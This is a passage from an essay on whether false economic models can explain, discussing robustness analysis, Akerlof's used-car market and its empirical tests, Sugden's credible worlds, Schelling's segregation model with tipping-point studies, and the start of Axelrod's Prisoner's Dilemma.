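No real transport cost works like a melting iceberg, so the model's result might depend on that assumption. In *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), Kuorikoski and colleagues report that it does not. Industry also gathers in one region when transport costs are linear, provided those costs are low, economies of scale are high and firms have strong market power. Gianmarco Ottaviano, Takatoshi Tabuchi and Jacques-François Thisse published a version with linear costs in 2002. They also changed how customers choose between goods, so their version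 tests more than the iceberg assumption.

The two versions contradict each other about how transport costs work. Lisciandra and Korbmacher (2021), in *Multiple models, one explanation*, argue that such models can still give coherent information about the same target because they share a structure. In both versions, transport costs something and firms have a reason to produce in one place.

The result is less secure when economists add another cause. In Elhanan Helpman's 1998 version, a limited supply of housing, instead of immobile farmers, keeps people from crowding together, and cheap transport spreads them out. Kuorikoski and colleagues can say that housing is a new substantial assumption, so Krugman's result still follows from Krugman's mechanism. But a government that wants to know what a new motorway will do to a poor region has to find out which of these forces is stronger there, and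 it can't learn that by changing the formula for transport costs.

### An objection from the assumptions that remain

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argue in *Buyer beware* (2011) that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis. They think it can help researchers discover hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Some false assumptions remain in every version of the model, however many economists change, and the result may depend on those. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also doubt that the versions are independent, since the same profession builds them with the same mathematical tools.

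One of their examples is Henry Horn's model of how one species of tree replaces another in a forest. Horn checked that his result did not depend on the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces a dead one, but he left other false assumptions in place. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that a single check is not enough, but reply that confidence comes in degrees and grows as other researchers, with different habits and an interest in proving the result wrong, try changing more of the assumptions.

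Kuorikoski and colleagues also reply that requiring every assumption to be true would rule out all models in every science. They note that a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant still represents gravity. This example supports them less than they suppose, because physicists know how the error affects the result. The value in the example is about 0.3 per cent too low, so the calculated force between two bodies is also about 0.3 per cent too low. Kuorikoski and colleagues themselves emphasise that economists have no theory for working out how their false assumptions affect their results, which is why economists turn to robustness analysis.

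Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, restates the objection as a dilemma. When a modeller replaces a false assumption, the new one is either true or false. If it is true, the modeller can use it and does not need robustness analysis. If it is false, the modeller has replaced one falsehood with another. Von Thünen's rings fit the first case, because the claim that transport costs more over longer distances is both true and enough to give the order of the crops. Krugman's model fits the second, because the assumption of straight-line costs is also false. Even so, if two quite different false assumptions lead to the same result, that gives some reason to think that neither is responsible for it.

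The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness analysis is not an empirical test, and that it is useful only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. It can show that a result follows from a mechanism, but not that the mechanism is at work in a real economy.

### Reiss's demand for a criterion

Reiss and the critics who defend the truth of models also disagree about robustness. Rol answers the paradox by looking more closely at what it means to call a model true. According to Lemmens, Hausman holds that a model explains only if its result is robust, in which case its true claims about causes provide the explanation.

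Reiss demands a criterion for telling a model's serious claims from the rest. He also accepts Hausman's test, but argues that economic models are hardly ever robust to the right kinds of change and so, by that test, do not explain.

This reply does not make the paradox any harder to escape. If a model that fails the test does not explain, then no false model explains. But economists must then give up many explanations they value, including Hotelling's explanation of why shops stand side by side. Reiss does not think they should give these up so easily.

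He sets a demanding standard for the right kind of change. The economist Deirdre McCloskey proposed, half as a joke about her profession, that for any assumptions leading to a conclusion there are others, as close to them as one likes, that lead to a very different conclusion. According to Lemmens, Reiss adds that there will also be nearby assumptions that lead to the same conclusion. Finding a few of those proves little, because the new model may be almost the same as the old one. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that the models need not be independent as a whole, as long as the assumptions that replace one another do not share the same faults.

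No one in this exchange offers a rule that works for every model, but for a particular model the question sometimes has an answer. Readers can work out from von Thünen's rent formula that the assumption of a straight-line transport cost affects how far from the town the boundary between crops lies, but not which crop grows nearer. The formula can't establish whether farmers around a real town choose their crops because of transport costs. That takes evidence, such as whether crops changed along the route of a new railway but not in similar places without one.

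## Used cars: whether a believable fiction can explain

Mäki's defence of von Thünen's model requires the model to be true about something that happens on real farms. The British economist Robert Sugden thinks a model can explain even if it is entirely fictional, as long as the fiction is similar enough to the world. One of his main examples is a model by the American economist George Akerlof, who used a market in second-hand cars to study what happens when sellers know more than buyers.

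Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car), suggested why a car loses much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. He argued that anyone selling a nearly new car may have found something wrong with it, so buyers won't pay the price of a new one. People usually explain the drop by the joy of owning something new. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, called the paper probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

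### A market without sales

In the model, a car's quality is a number between 0 and 2, and every quality in that range is equally common. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer. If a car's quality is 1, both sides would gain from a sale at 1.2. But only the owner knows the quality, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price, *p*.

Owners offer only the cars that are worth less to them than *p*. If *p* is 2 or less, the average quality of the cars on offer is *p*/2. Buyers know this average and value a car at 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4, which is less than the price. If *p* is above 2, every car is on offer, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car sells at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

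Suppose that sellers ask for 2 and then keep cutting the price to whatever buyers think the cars are worth:

| Price | Share of cars on offer | Average quality | Value to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 1.13 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Each price cut drives out the best of the remaining cars, so average quality falls again and the price is still too high for buyers. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, every car could be sold, because owners would value any car at 1 and buyers would value it at 1.5. Akerlof calculates that the owners' extra knowledge leaves the two groups together worse off by half a unit of value per car.

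Akerlof did not claim that the model was realistic. In it, a tenth car is as useful to its owner as the first. He wrote that he chose the car market because it was concrete and easy to understand, "rather than for its importance or realism".

The collapse depends on the numbers assumed. If the worst car has a quality of 0.5 instead of 0, the cars on offer at a price of 1.5 have an average quality of 1 and are worth 1.5 to buyers, so two-thirds of all cars can sell. If the worst car is still worthless but buyers value cars at 2.5 times their quality, every car can sell at a price of 2. In *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets*, Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri added a market for new cars and found that the used market never shuts down.

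A weaker result still holds after these changes. Owners sell their worst cars first, so whenever they keep some cars, the ones for sale are worse on average than the ones they keep. Economists call this adverse selection.

### Trucks, auctions and safety inspections

Americans bought about 16 million used cars in 1986, so the market had plainly not collapsed. Researchers have looked for adverse selection instead.

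In 1982, Eric Bond used a government survey of pickup trucks to test whether owners get rid of their bad trucks. If they do, trucks bought used should need more maintenance than trucks of the same age and mileage that are still with their first owner. According to Emons and Sheldon (2002), in *The Market for Used Cars*, Bond found across this study and a follow-up that there was no difference among trucks less than ten years old, but that older trucks that had recently changed hands needed more frequent repairs.

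In *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, Genesove (1993) studied an auction where dealers sell cars to one another. Each car is up for sale for about a minute and a half. Bidders can look under the hood and check the air conditioning, but they can't test the brakes. Some sellers also deal in new cars, while others sell only used ones. A dealer who auctions only a few of the cars that customers trade in will probably pick the worst, while one who auctions most of them must include some good ones. Genesove therefore asked dealers within 150 miles what share of their trade-ins they sold wholesale. He compared the 83 replies with the winning bids on 893 cars in the summer of 1989.

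| Model year | Share sold wholesale by new-car dealers | Share sold wholesale by used-car dealers | Extra price for new-car dealers' cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 26% | 28% | 10% |
| 1987 | 29% | 25% | −8% |
| 1986 | 33% | 23% | −2% |
| 1985 | 43% | 27% | 4% |
| 1984 | 55% | 28% | 17% |

Under adverse selection, new-car dealers should get more for their 1984 and 1985 cars. They got about $400 more for the 1984 cars, but none of the other differences is distinguishable from zero. When Genesove tested the two years together, a result at least this strong had an 11 per cent probability of occurring without adverse selection, and he called the evidence weak. He also found that cars with only one previous owner sold for 9 per cent more. This also fits Akerlof's reasoning, since no one had yet bought these cars second-hand, been disappointed and resold them.

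In the Swiss canton of Basle-City, the authorities inspect all cars regularly and some cars when they are sold. Emons and Sheldon used records of 5,333 inspections of cars from 1985. Inspectors found a defect in 47 per cent of cars that private owners were selling, compared with 25 per cent of cars that were due for a regular inspection. Private sellers' cars were still worse after allowing for their higher mileage. Only 17 per cent of dealers' cars had a defect, probably because dealers check and repair their cars before selling them.

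Emons and Sheldon also count the dealers' good record in Akerlof's favour, because he had expected warranties and reputations to develop as remedies for hidden quality. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because good cars can then count as evidence for it as well as bad ones. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance which they expect from which sellers, as Genesove did.

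Emons and Sheldon also tested whether buyers are ignorant. People who discover that they have bought a lemon should try to sell it soon, so the chance of a resale should fall the longer someone has owned a car. The chance did fall, though they concluded that the lemons problem was not widespread.

In the newest study, *Durables and lemons*, Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026) used Danish records linking car ownership to income and wealth to estimate the loss from hidden quality. In a working-paper version, they put this loss at 12 per cent of the price in the first year of ownership and found that it declines sharply after that. The market survives because people whose income drops sell good cars as well as bad ones. But they assume that only sellers know the true condition of their cars. Their calculation measures how much hidden quality matters if this is right, so it does not independently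 test the assumption.

Together, these studies provide evidence of adverse selection in some parts of the market, mainly among older cars and private sellers, but not of the collapse that Akerlof derived.

### From an imaginary market to a real one

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Sugden treats Akerlof's market as an imaginary place. Akerlof decides how people there behave and works out the consequences. Sugden sees drawing a conclusion about real markets from this imaginary one as a kind of induction. If researchers find that the same cause has produced the same pattern in six cities, they have some reason to think that it did so in a seventh. For Sugden, an invented model can serve as one of the six cases.

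In his reply to Reiss, Sugden describes two forms that this reasoning can take. For used cars, the fuller one goes like this:

1. In the model, hidden quality makes nearly new cars cheap.
2. Real sellers know more than buyers about their cars.
3. Nearly new cars really are cheap.
4. So there is some reason to believe that hidden quality makes them cheap in the real world.

The other form, abduction, leaves out the second step and infers it from the rest. The low price of nearly new cars is then evidence that sellers know something buyers don't. This argument is weaker because the joy of owning a new car would also make nearly new ones cheap.

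Sugden says our confidence in such an inference should depend partly on how robust the model's result is, but mostly on how similar the model's world is to ours. One kind of similarity is credibility, which means that the model's world could be real, given what we know about how the world works. Sugden compares such a world to the setting of a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but are like people who might have. Credibility in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to explain. Mäki would call such a model true about one mechanism, but Sugden thinks this only restates the claim that the model explains.

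Nobody designed the six cities to show the pattern, whereas Akerlof could have kept adjusting his assumptions until the market collapsed. Sugden answers that it is hard to build a simple model that reproduces something real while obeying the constraints economists accept, so success is surprising and gives the model's explanation some support. That support is weak by itself, though. Hotelling's street is about as credible whichever formula for transport costs it uses, but the formula determines whether the shops move together or apart. An economist who had seen only one version would have been just as surprised by its success.

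### Economists' sense of what is credible

Reiss's main objection is that what people find credible depends on their upbringing, values and education. Economists are trained to like models that use mathematics, rational choice and equilibrium. Reiss sees no reason why a model with these features should explain anything better than one without them.

Sugden replies that Reiss has changed the meaning of "credibility". Reiss defines it as whatever makes economists accept a model, while Sugden means that the model's world could be real. But Sugden concedes that people will disagree about this too. Suppose one economist thinks most people choose rationally most of the time, and another thinks they rely on rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes. A model with rational buyers will seem more like the real world to the first economist, who will therefore find it more explanatory than the second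 will.

Before rejecting Sugden's view, Reiss tried to defend it with Kitcher's account of explanation as unification. On that account, when economists favour rational choice and equilibrium, they might be favouring patterns of argument that explain.

Reiss also rejected the idea that economic models explain by unifying, because he thought they unify only in appearance. Kitcher requires a pattern to be stringent, meaning that it limits what people can derive from it. His example of a pattern that fails this test is "God wants it to happen, and whatever God wants happens", which explains nothing because it fits every event. In Reiss's view, economic models share a style of argument, but it leaves modellers too free to choose details that give the result they want.

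In Akerlof's model, no cars sell if buyers value them at 1.5 times their quality, but all of them can sell if the multiple is 2.5. An economist who has already seen the market can therefore pick the multiple that fits.

Adverse selection, however, is a stricter pattern than rational choice in general, because it fixes the direction of the result once researchers know who can choose what to sell. Emons and Sheldon list several studies that use it this way. Cherry growers who sort their fruit can sell the large cherries separately, so the small ones they sell as a minimum grade should be worth less than unsorted cherries, and they do sell for less. Racehorse breeders who also race can keep their most promising horses, and they get lower prices for similar horses than breeders who sell all of theirs. Employers can choose whom to lay off unless a whole plant closes, and laid-off workers earn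 less in their next jobs than workers whose plant closed. Any of these comparisons could have had the opposite result. If unification explains, Akerlof's idea has a better claim to explain than most of the models Reiss had in mind.

### Who decides what counts as an explanation

Sugden also replies more generally that Reiss wants rational criteria for certifying which explanations are valid, and that philosophy can't supply them. He thinks that once someone has found the right similarities, it is a mistake to demand a further reason why the model "genuinely" explains. He is inclined to call explanatoriness "ultimately a psychological notion". In his view, a group of researchers earns its authority by discovering regularities that are unexpected but predictable, not by following philosophers' rules.

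This reply gives up more than it needs to. Sugden's argument ends with the claim that hidden quality makes nearly new cars cheap in the real world. If buyers knew everything about every car, that claim would be false and would not explain the price, just as too much sun did not explain the lemon tree's yellow leaves. Sugden can therefore hold that Akerlof's market is a fiction without holding that a false account of real markets explains their prices.

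In *Do fictions explain?*, the philosopher James Nguyen similarly argues that a fictional model can explain how something behaves if it correctly represents what the behaviour depends on. The model may be wrong about why this dependence holds. In the car market, it would have to be right that prices would rise if buyers could see quality, but could be wrong about how buyers reason. Nguyen concludes that explanatory fictions are compatible with the idea that an explanation must be accurate about the thing it explains. Brandelet, in *Can fiction and veritism go hand in hand?*, also uses credible worlds to defend a truth-based view of explanation, rather than to replace it, as Sugden does.

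In his rejoinder, Reiss complained that Sugden still had not said what makes economic models explanatory. He then sketched an account that he thought would suit Sugden. It is instrumentalist, meaning it judges an explanation by how well it serves people's purposes rather than by whether it is true. This fits another remark in the rejoinder, reported by Lemmens, that what counts as explanatory depends on the practical and intellectual aims of an inquiry. Sugden had given up the truth requirement so that he could still claim that models explain, but Reiss argued that economic models don't explain by the instrumentalist standard either.

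Whether Akerlof's model succeeds depends on what it is used for. It gave Genesove a reason to compare two kinds of dealer and a prediction about which would get the higher price, and the prediction was right for one of the two years. Sugden could fairly call that a modest success at finding unexpected regularities. The model is much less useful for predicting the size of the discount on a nearly new car, which Blundell and colleagues needed nearly two decades of Danish records to estimate.

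### Models as analogies and fables

Some economists describe their own models much as Sugden does. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler argue in *Economic Models as Analogies* (2014) that economists often reason from cases instead of general rules. A doctor may treat a patient by recalling similar patients, and an economist may approach a problem by recalling similar markets, experiments and models. On this view, a model is an invented case, and Bond's finding about younger trucks is another case to consider alongside Akerlof's model, not a refutation of it. Bond's finding is the more relevant case for anybody buying a five-year-old truck.

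This explains why economists keep models they know to be false. It also leaves the hardest part to the model's user, who must judge which case is most similar to the problem at hand.

Ariel Rubinstein, a game theorist, goes further and sees little difference between a model and a fable. A fable leaves out most details and isn't presented as fact, but listeners may remember its lesson when they meet something similar. Rubinstein doubts that economic theory is much use for predictions or practical advice, and values it for sharpening people's thinking about economic life. Nancy Cartwright thinks many models are closer to parables, whose moral is left unstated. For example, Akerlof's story could lead a government to make sellers disclose defects, or to leave the problem to dealers with reputations to protect.

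Akerlof wanted his model to do more than a fable does, and argued that it helped explain why Americans over 65 had so much trouble buying medical insurance. As the price rises, healthy people drop out, so the remaining customers cost more to insure, and there may be no price at which an insurer can break even. He called this a major argument for Medicare, the government's insurance programme for older people. The argument depends on older people knowing more about their health than insurers can find out.

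Akerlof cited insurance textbooks that describe this problem and a 1956 survey in which 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 per cent of those over 65. The survey is weak evidence for hidden information, because the most common kind of medical insurance came with a job, and most people over 65 had retired.

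## Segregated neighbourhoods on a checkerboard: showing how something could happen

Sugden's other main example of a credible world is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling, an economist then at Harvard, had nothing to read on a flight, so he experimented with patterns on paper. At home he continued with his twelve-year-old son, using the boy's coin collection, as Ubarevičienė, van Ham and Tammaru (2024) recount in *Fifty years after the Schelling's Models of Segregation*. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) used the resulting game to study how black and white Americans come to live apart, though he noted that it would apply to any two groups, such as officers and enlisted men.

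### Pennies and nickels

The player scatters two kinds of coin at random over a board of squares and leaves some squares empty. A coin's neighbours are the coins on the eight squares around it. If fewer than half of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, the player moves it to the nearest empty square where at least half would be. The game ends when no coin needs to move.

Here is a small board with seven pennies (P), six nickels (N) and three empty squares:

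| Row | Start | After four moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P P N · | P N N N |
| 2 | N P N N | · P N N |
| 3 | P · P N | P P · N |
| 4 | P N · P | P · P P |

Working from the top left, the player makes these moves:

1. The second penny in the top row has two pennies among its five neighbours. It goes to the empty square in row 3, where four of seven neighbours are pennies.
2. The nickel at the left of row 2 touches four pennies and no nickels. It takes the square that the penny has just left, where two of its four neighbours are nickels.
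3. The penny in the third square of row 3 now has three pennies among seven neighbours. It moves down one square, where the split is two and two.
4. The nickel in the bottom row touches four pennies and no nickels. It crosses the board to the top right corner, where all three neighbours are nickels.

Every coin now satisfies the rule. The share of neighbours of the same kind has risen from 44 to 72 per cent, although the rule requires only half.

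Schelling's own board had 208 squares and 138 counters. At the start, the share of neighbours of the same colour averaged 53 per cent for one colour and 46 per cent for the other. By the end of one game, these averages were about 83 and 80 per cent, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When he moved the counters in a different order, they separated even more.

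How segregated the board becomes depends heavily on the share of like neighbours each counter requires. When Schelling's counters required about a third, like neighbours ended up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. When they required half or more, the ratio was upwards of 4 to 1. American Scientist (2013) describes a computer version with a few thousand squares, in which unhappy agents move to an empty square chosen at random. The board still looks random when the required share is a quarter or less, and forms patches like camouflage as the share approaches a half. The pattern persists under many other changes to the rules. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) sorts 54 versions of the model into just three classes, according to how many abrupt transitions each goes through.

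### What one possible case can refute

Real people have to pay for their homes and choose them for many reasons besides their neighbours' colour. Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2009 that we can learn from the checkerboard model even if it resembles nothing real. Many people had believed that segregation must come from racist preferences. Sugden describes this more fully as the belief that segregation must come from either deliberate public policy or a strong wish to live apart. A single possible exception is enough to disprove a claim that something must be so, even if the exception doesn't exist anywhere. For Grüne-Yanoff, the checkerboard is such an exception as long as people judge it credible, so that it counts as a relevant possibility.

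Schelling's model refutes a narrower belief than it first appears to. His counters do respond to colour, and he called the choices they represent "discriminatory", but he showed that they need not dislike the other colour. In one version, each counter needed three of its own colour on the eight surrounding squares, and it made no difference whether the other squares held the other colour or were empty. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours still ended up alike. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, went further and gave their agents a preference for being in the minority. The agents still tended to separate, provided they cared about the make-up of the wider community and not just their immediate neighbours.

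Schelling's counterexample shows that segregation can arise without laws or strong prejudice, but these could still be its usual causes. The counterexample would hold even if they had produced every segregated neighbourhood in America.

Grüne-Yanoff later used the idea of possibility to answer Reiss. If economists offer a model only as a how-possibly explanation, they are not claiming that it explains what happened, so its false assumptions do not conflict with the requirement that explanations be true. Since he also thinks some models may be true, he rejects two of Reiss's three claims and concludes that the paradox disappears.

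Reiss objects that a possibility does not explain any actual city. Someone who asks why Chicago is segregated wants to know what happened in Chicago. Schelling's and Muldoon's results strengthen this objection, because they show that many different motives lead to the same pattern. Schelling warned that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern. Grüne-Yanoff can accept all this, but then economists who thought the checkerboard explained real segregation have to withdraw that claim. Doing so gives up one of Reiss's three beliefs rather than showing that all three are compatible.

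Verreault-Julien (2019), in *Understanding With Models*, a thesis that Reiss co-supervised, tries to reduce that drawback by suggesting that models may give understanding even when they do not explain. Someone who has played Schelling's game has learned that a city's residents can be much less separatist than its segregated neighbourhoods suggest. But this is knowledge of what mild preferences can lead to, so the player still doesn't know which preferences Chicagoans have.

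### Which possibilities are worth having

A story in which a wizard sorts the residents by colour also shows, in a sense, how a city could become segregated. In *How-Possibly Explanations in Economics*, Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien (2020) argue that not every such story is acceptable as an explanation. They distinguish two kinds of how-possibly explanation and set a standard for each.

An *epistemic* one describes what may have happened, for all we know, so it must be consistent with all the relevant knowledge. Their example of a success is Krugman's 1979 trade model, which accounted for trade between countries when neither had a comparative advantage, meaning neither was relatively better at making particular goods. There was little evidence that the causes in the model were the real ones, but nothing known at the time ruled them out. Krugman's later model of why factories gather in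 one region is less successful, because its critics point to extensive evidence on how firms choose locations, which the model cannot accommodate.

An *objective* how-possibly explanation describes something that could happen even though we know it did not. Its assumptions may contradict known facts, but the possibility must be real and it must matter, for instance because many people believe it is impossible. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien add that many economic models do not meet this standard.

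The checkerboard model does well by the second standard, since it corrected a belief that people held. Whether it meets the first depends on what is claimed. What historians know about landlords, lenders and governments is inconsistent with the claim that mild preferences alone segregated American cities, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that mild preferences contributed.

*Understanding with theoretical models* (Ylikoski and Aydinonat, 2011) distinguishes a causal scenario, which describes how a particular outcome came about, from a causal mechanism scheme, an abstract pattern from which researchers can build many scenarios. Schelling's model supplies a scheme, adding a possible explanation that anyone studying a real city has to consider. Ylikoski and Aydinonat think this improves understanding even if the mechanism turns out not to have caused that city's segregation.

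Suppose a survey finds that nearly everyone in a segregated city is happy to live in a mixed street. Before Schelling, a researcher might have concluded that discrimination or income must be responsible for the segregation. A researcher who knows his model has to ask what respondents meant by "mixed", because wanting at least half of one's neighbours to be from one's own group has very different results from wanting at least a third. Considering more possible explanations makes the researcher's conclusion harder to reach but better supported.

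Aydinonat (2007), in *Models, conjectures and exploration*, calls the checkerboard model a partial potential explanation. It is potential because nobody has shown that its mechanism was at work, and partial because other causes also segregate cities.

Reiss asks why anyone who values models mainly as a source of hypotheses should bother to build them, when crystal balls or "consciousness-enhancing drugs" would be easier and, in some cases, more fun. Priori (2025) answers this question in *Simulare per spiegare*, which defends agent-based models, the family of computer simulations to which Schelling's game belongs. In these models, many individuals follow simple rules and the researcher watches what emerges. Because every step is explicit, researchers can also discard a mechanism that fails to produce the outcome. For example, a few games on the board show that a demand for a third of like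 neighbours does not segregate a city sharply, at least when the two groups are of equal size.

Priori classes explanations from agent-based models as how-possibly explanations, but denies that this makes them inferior. She cites the motto of Joshua Epstein, a leading advocate of these simulations: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence!" Epstein treats growing a pattern in a simulation as necessary for explaining it. Growing the pattern cannot be sufficient, because Muldoon and colleagues grew the same one from nearly the opposite preference.

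### What people say they want

Ubarevičienė and her co-authors say a full test of Schelling's idea would have three steps. Researchers would establish what kind of neighbours people prefer, then how those preferences affect where people move, and finally what pattern the moves produce. Most studies take only one or two steps and assume the rest.

The geographer William Clark took the first step in the early 1990s with surveys of what mixture of neighbours people would like. Black respondents most often wanted an even mix, while white respondents tended to want a clear white majority. Schelling had shown by simple arithmetic why such preferences conflict. If white residents insist on a neighbourhood that is at least three-quarters white and black residents on one that is at least a third black, no mixture satisfies both, because the two shares add up to more than 100%.

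Clark and the sociologist Mark Fossett put preferences of this kind into a simulated city with several ethnic groups, and concluded in 2008 that they could sustain substantial segregation even without discrimination. Using these preferences makes the model's residents more like real people, though people don't always buy houses according to the preferences they report to interviewers.

Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2006. In Schelling's game, a coin moves if 49 per cent of its neighbours are like it, but stays whether the share is 50 per cent or 100. Bruch and Mare looked at existing surveys in which people had rated imaginary neighbourhoods, and found that the answers changed gradually with the racial mix, without a jump at any threshold. In their simulations, only preferences with such a jump led to high segregation. They concluded that racial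 preferences alone might not account for the segregation of American cities, and that sorting by both income and race might produce more segregation than sorting by either alone.

Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy replied in 2009 that gradual preferences can segregate a city too. They argued that the outcome depends on how reliably people act on small differences. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people choose between an area where 40 per cent of residents belong to their own group and one where 60 per cent do. If they pick the second area 55 per cent of the time, chance undoes most of the sorting, but if they pick it 90 per cent of the time, nearly every move separates the groups further. In both cases, the preference can rise smoothly with the share of neighbours from their own group.

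This dispute turned a question about the model into a measurable one about how much a family's choice of home depends on its neighbours' race, and how much on jobs, prices and luck. It also shows that the original game was far from settling the matter. The game's sharp threshold looked like a simplification made for convenience, like Hotelling's straight-line transport costs.

Experiments with people give a further reason for caution. In 2016, Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues had volunteers play a version of the game. The volunteers behaved slightly differently from the simulated agents, and these small differences led to patterns of segregation that the model had not predicted.

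### Tipping points in Chicago

Schelling's second model describes a single neighbourhood with fixed boundaries, in which some white residents are more tolerant than others. If the minority share rises past what the least tolerant will accept, they leave. When minority families take their homes, the share rises again and the next least tolerant leave. Once the minority share passes a critical level, called the tipping point, the neighbourhood may lose nearly all its white residents. The reasoning resembles Akerlof's, in which each price cut drives out the best of the remaining cars.

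David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein looked for such points in American census records from 1970 to 2000. If tipping occurs, areas just above the critical minority share should lose white residents much faster than areas just below it. In 2008 they reported sudden drops in white population growth in most cities, at minority shares of about 5 to 20 per cent. In one striking case, Chicago in the 1970s, growth fell by roughly 30 percentage points at a minority share of 5.7 per cent.

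Davis, Easton and Thies (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* and found that, after two changes in method, every statistically significant drop became a precisely measured zero. They compared areas close to the supposed tipping point, now the preferred method, instead of fitting one curve to all areas. They also left out areas whose total population had grown by more than 60 per cent in a decade, since tipping is about white people leaving and new suburbs should not affect it. In Chicago, the original result seems to have come from white families moving into thinly populated suburbs where few minority families lived. The areas below the threshold had gained white residents, which made the areas above it look as though they had tipped.

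Davis and colleagues found that the most drastic racial change happened at the borders between white and minority areas. They expected this from a model in which people care about who lives in nearby neighbourhoods as well as their own, as they do on the checkerboard, and they did not conclude that Schelling was wrong. The finding supports the checkerboard over the simple tipping model, but it does not show that preferences caused the change. An estate agent who showed black families only houses next to existing black neighbourhoods would also concentrate change at the borders.

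### When families could not choose

The coins can move to any empty square, but for much of the twentieth century black Americans were shut out of many neighbourhoods. Many deeds contained covenants that forbade owners to sell or let to black families, and courts enforced them until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1948. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages from 1934, recommended such covenants in its manual for valuers. Congress did not outlaw discrimination in most housing until 1968.

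Housing prices offer one way to tell whether segregation comes from exclusion or choice. If whites shut black families out of most of a city, those families compete for the few homes left to them and pay more for similar housing. If whites separate themselves by choice, they pay extra to live in white areas. In 1999, the economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jacob Vigdor made this comparison and attributed mid-twentieth-century segregation to collective action by whites to keep black people out. By 1990, they found, whites were paying more than blacks to live in mostly white areas, which suggests that much of the segregation by then came from separate individual decisions.

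Exclusion had not ended, however. In 2012 the US housing department sent out pairs of equally qualified home seekers, one black and one white. Agents told the black buyers of roughly 17 per cent fewer homes than they told the white buyers of.

Schelling named organised discrimination and differences in income as causes of segregation that his game left out, and wrote that his own subject, individual preferences, might rank third behind them in social importance. Later researchers have mostly failed to separate these causes. Ubarevičienė and her co-authors reviewed 60 influential studies that cite Schelling and use data on real populations. Many of these studies either do not distinguish preferences from other causes or cannot measure the difference. Families who move to areas where their own group is common may prefer to live there, or may have found no one willing to sell to them elsewhere.

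### From a possible city to an actual one

Çevik (2025), in *How Could Models in Economics Possibly Provide 'How-Actually' Explanations?*, thinks that philosophers now understate what economic models can explain. One of his examples is the personal computer market in the 1980s. IBM launched its machine in 1981 with little competition and charged a high price. Compaq, Dell and others then entered the market, supply rose and prices fell. Çevik argues that the textbook model of perfect competition explains why IBM could not keep its high profits after they entered, even though the model describes a market that never existed.

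Çevik's argument relies on stating the question as a contrast. Krugman's two-region model cannot explain why industry gathered in one place rather than another, but it may explain why industry gathered instead of spreading out. The choice of contrast depends on what the researcher wants to know, but Çevik holds that, given that choice, whether the explanation is correct is an objective matter.

The computer example is less secure than he suggests. Electronic components also became much cheaper in those years, and economists cannot tell from the model how much of the fall in price this caused. Entry is a plausible cause because of the record of who entered the market and when, and any evidence that separates its effect from that of cheaper parts. Jennifer Jhun makes a similar point about central banks in a 2021 conference session, INEM's *Modality and How-Possibly Explanations in Economics*.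 She argues that each of the Bank of England's models gives only a thin possibility by itself, and that economists reach actual explanations by combining several models and finding out when their conditions hold.

Çevik's most useful distinction for Schelling's model is between whether a conditional claim is true and whether it applies. Anyone can use coins on a checkerboard to check the claim that if people want half their neighbours to be like themselves and can move freely, they will probably end up far more separated than their preferences require. The claim applies to Chicago only if people there have those preferences and can move freely. Black families in Chicago could not move freely in 1940, so the claim cannot be the whole explanation of how the city became segregated.

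Schelling's model has a better chance of explaining why segregation lasted after the law changed. Schelling pointed out that if two groups already live entirely apart, and nobody will accept being in too small a minority, no one will move first. Separation that began with covenants could then continue without them, even if everybody would accept a mixed street. Showing that this happened would require evidence of black families who could afford homes in white areas, and whom agents and lenders would have served, but who stayed away because too few other black families had moved there.

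## Trench truces and spectrum auctions: the case that economic models do not explain

Soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War often wrote down why they held their fire, whereas few records show why a particular family in Chicago moved where it did. Between the major battles, many units on both sides kept informal truces in defiance of their generals. A British staff officer touring the trenches was astonished to see German soldiers walking about within rifle range while the British took no notice. In 1980, the British sociologist Tony Ashworth published an account of how these truces worked, based on diaries, letters and reminiscences from nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions. Four years later, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod explained the same truces with a model, so readers can compare his explanation with Ashworth's account.

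### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With his payoffs, a player earns these points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Other payoffs ranked in the same order also make a Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other, which here would average 2.5 points per round.

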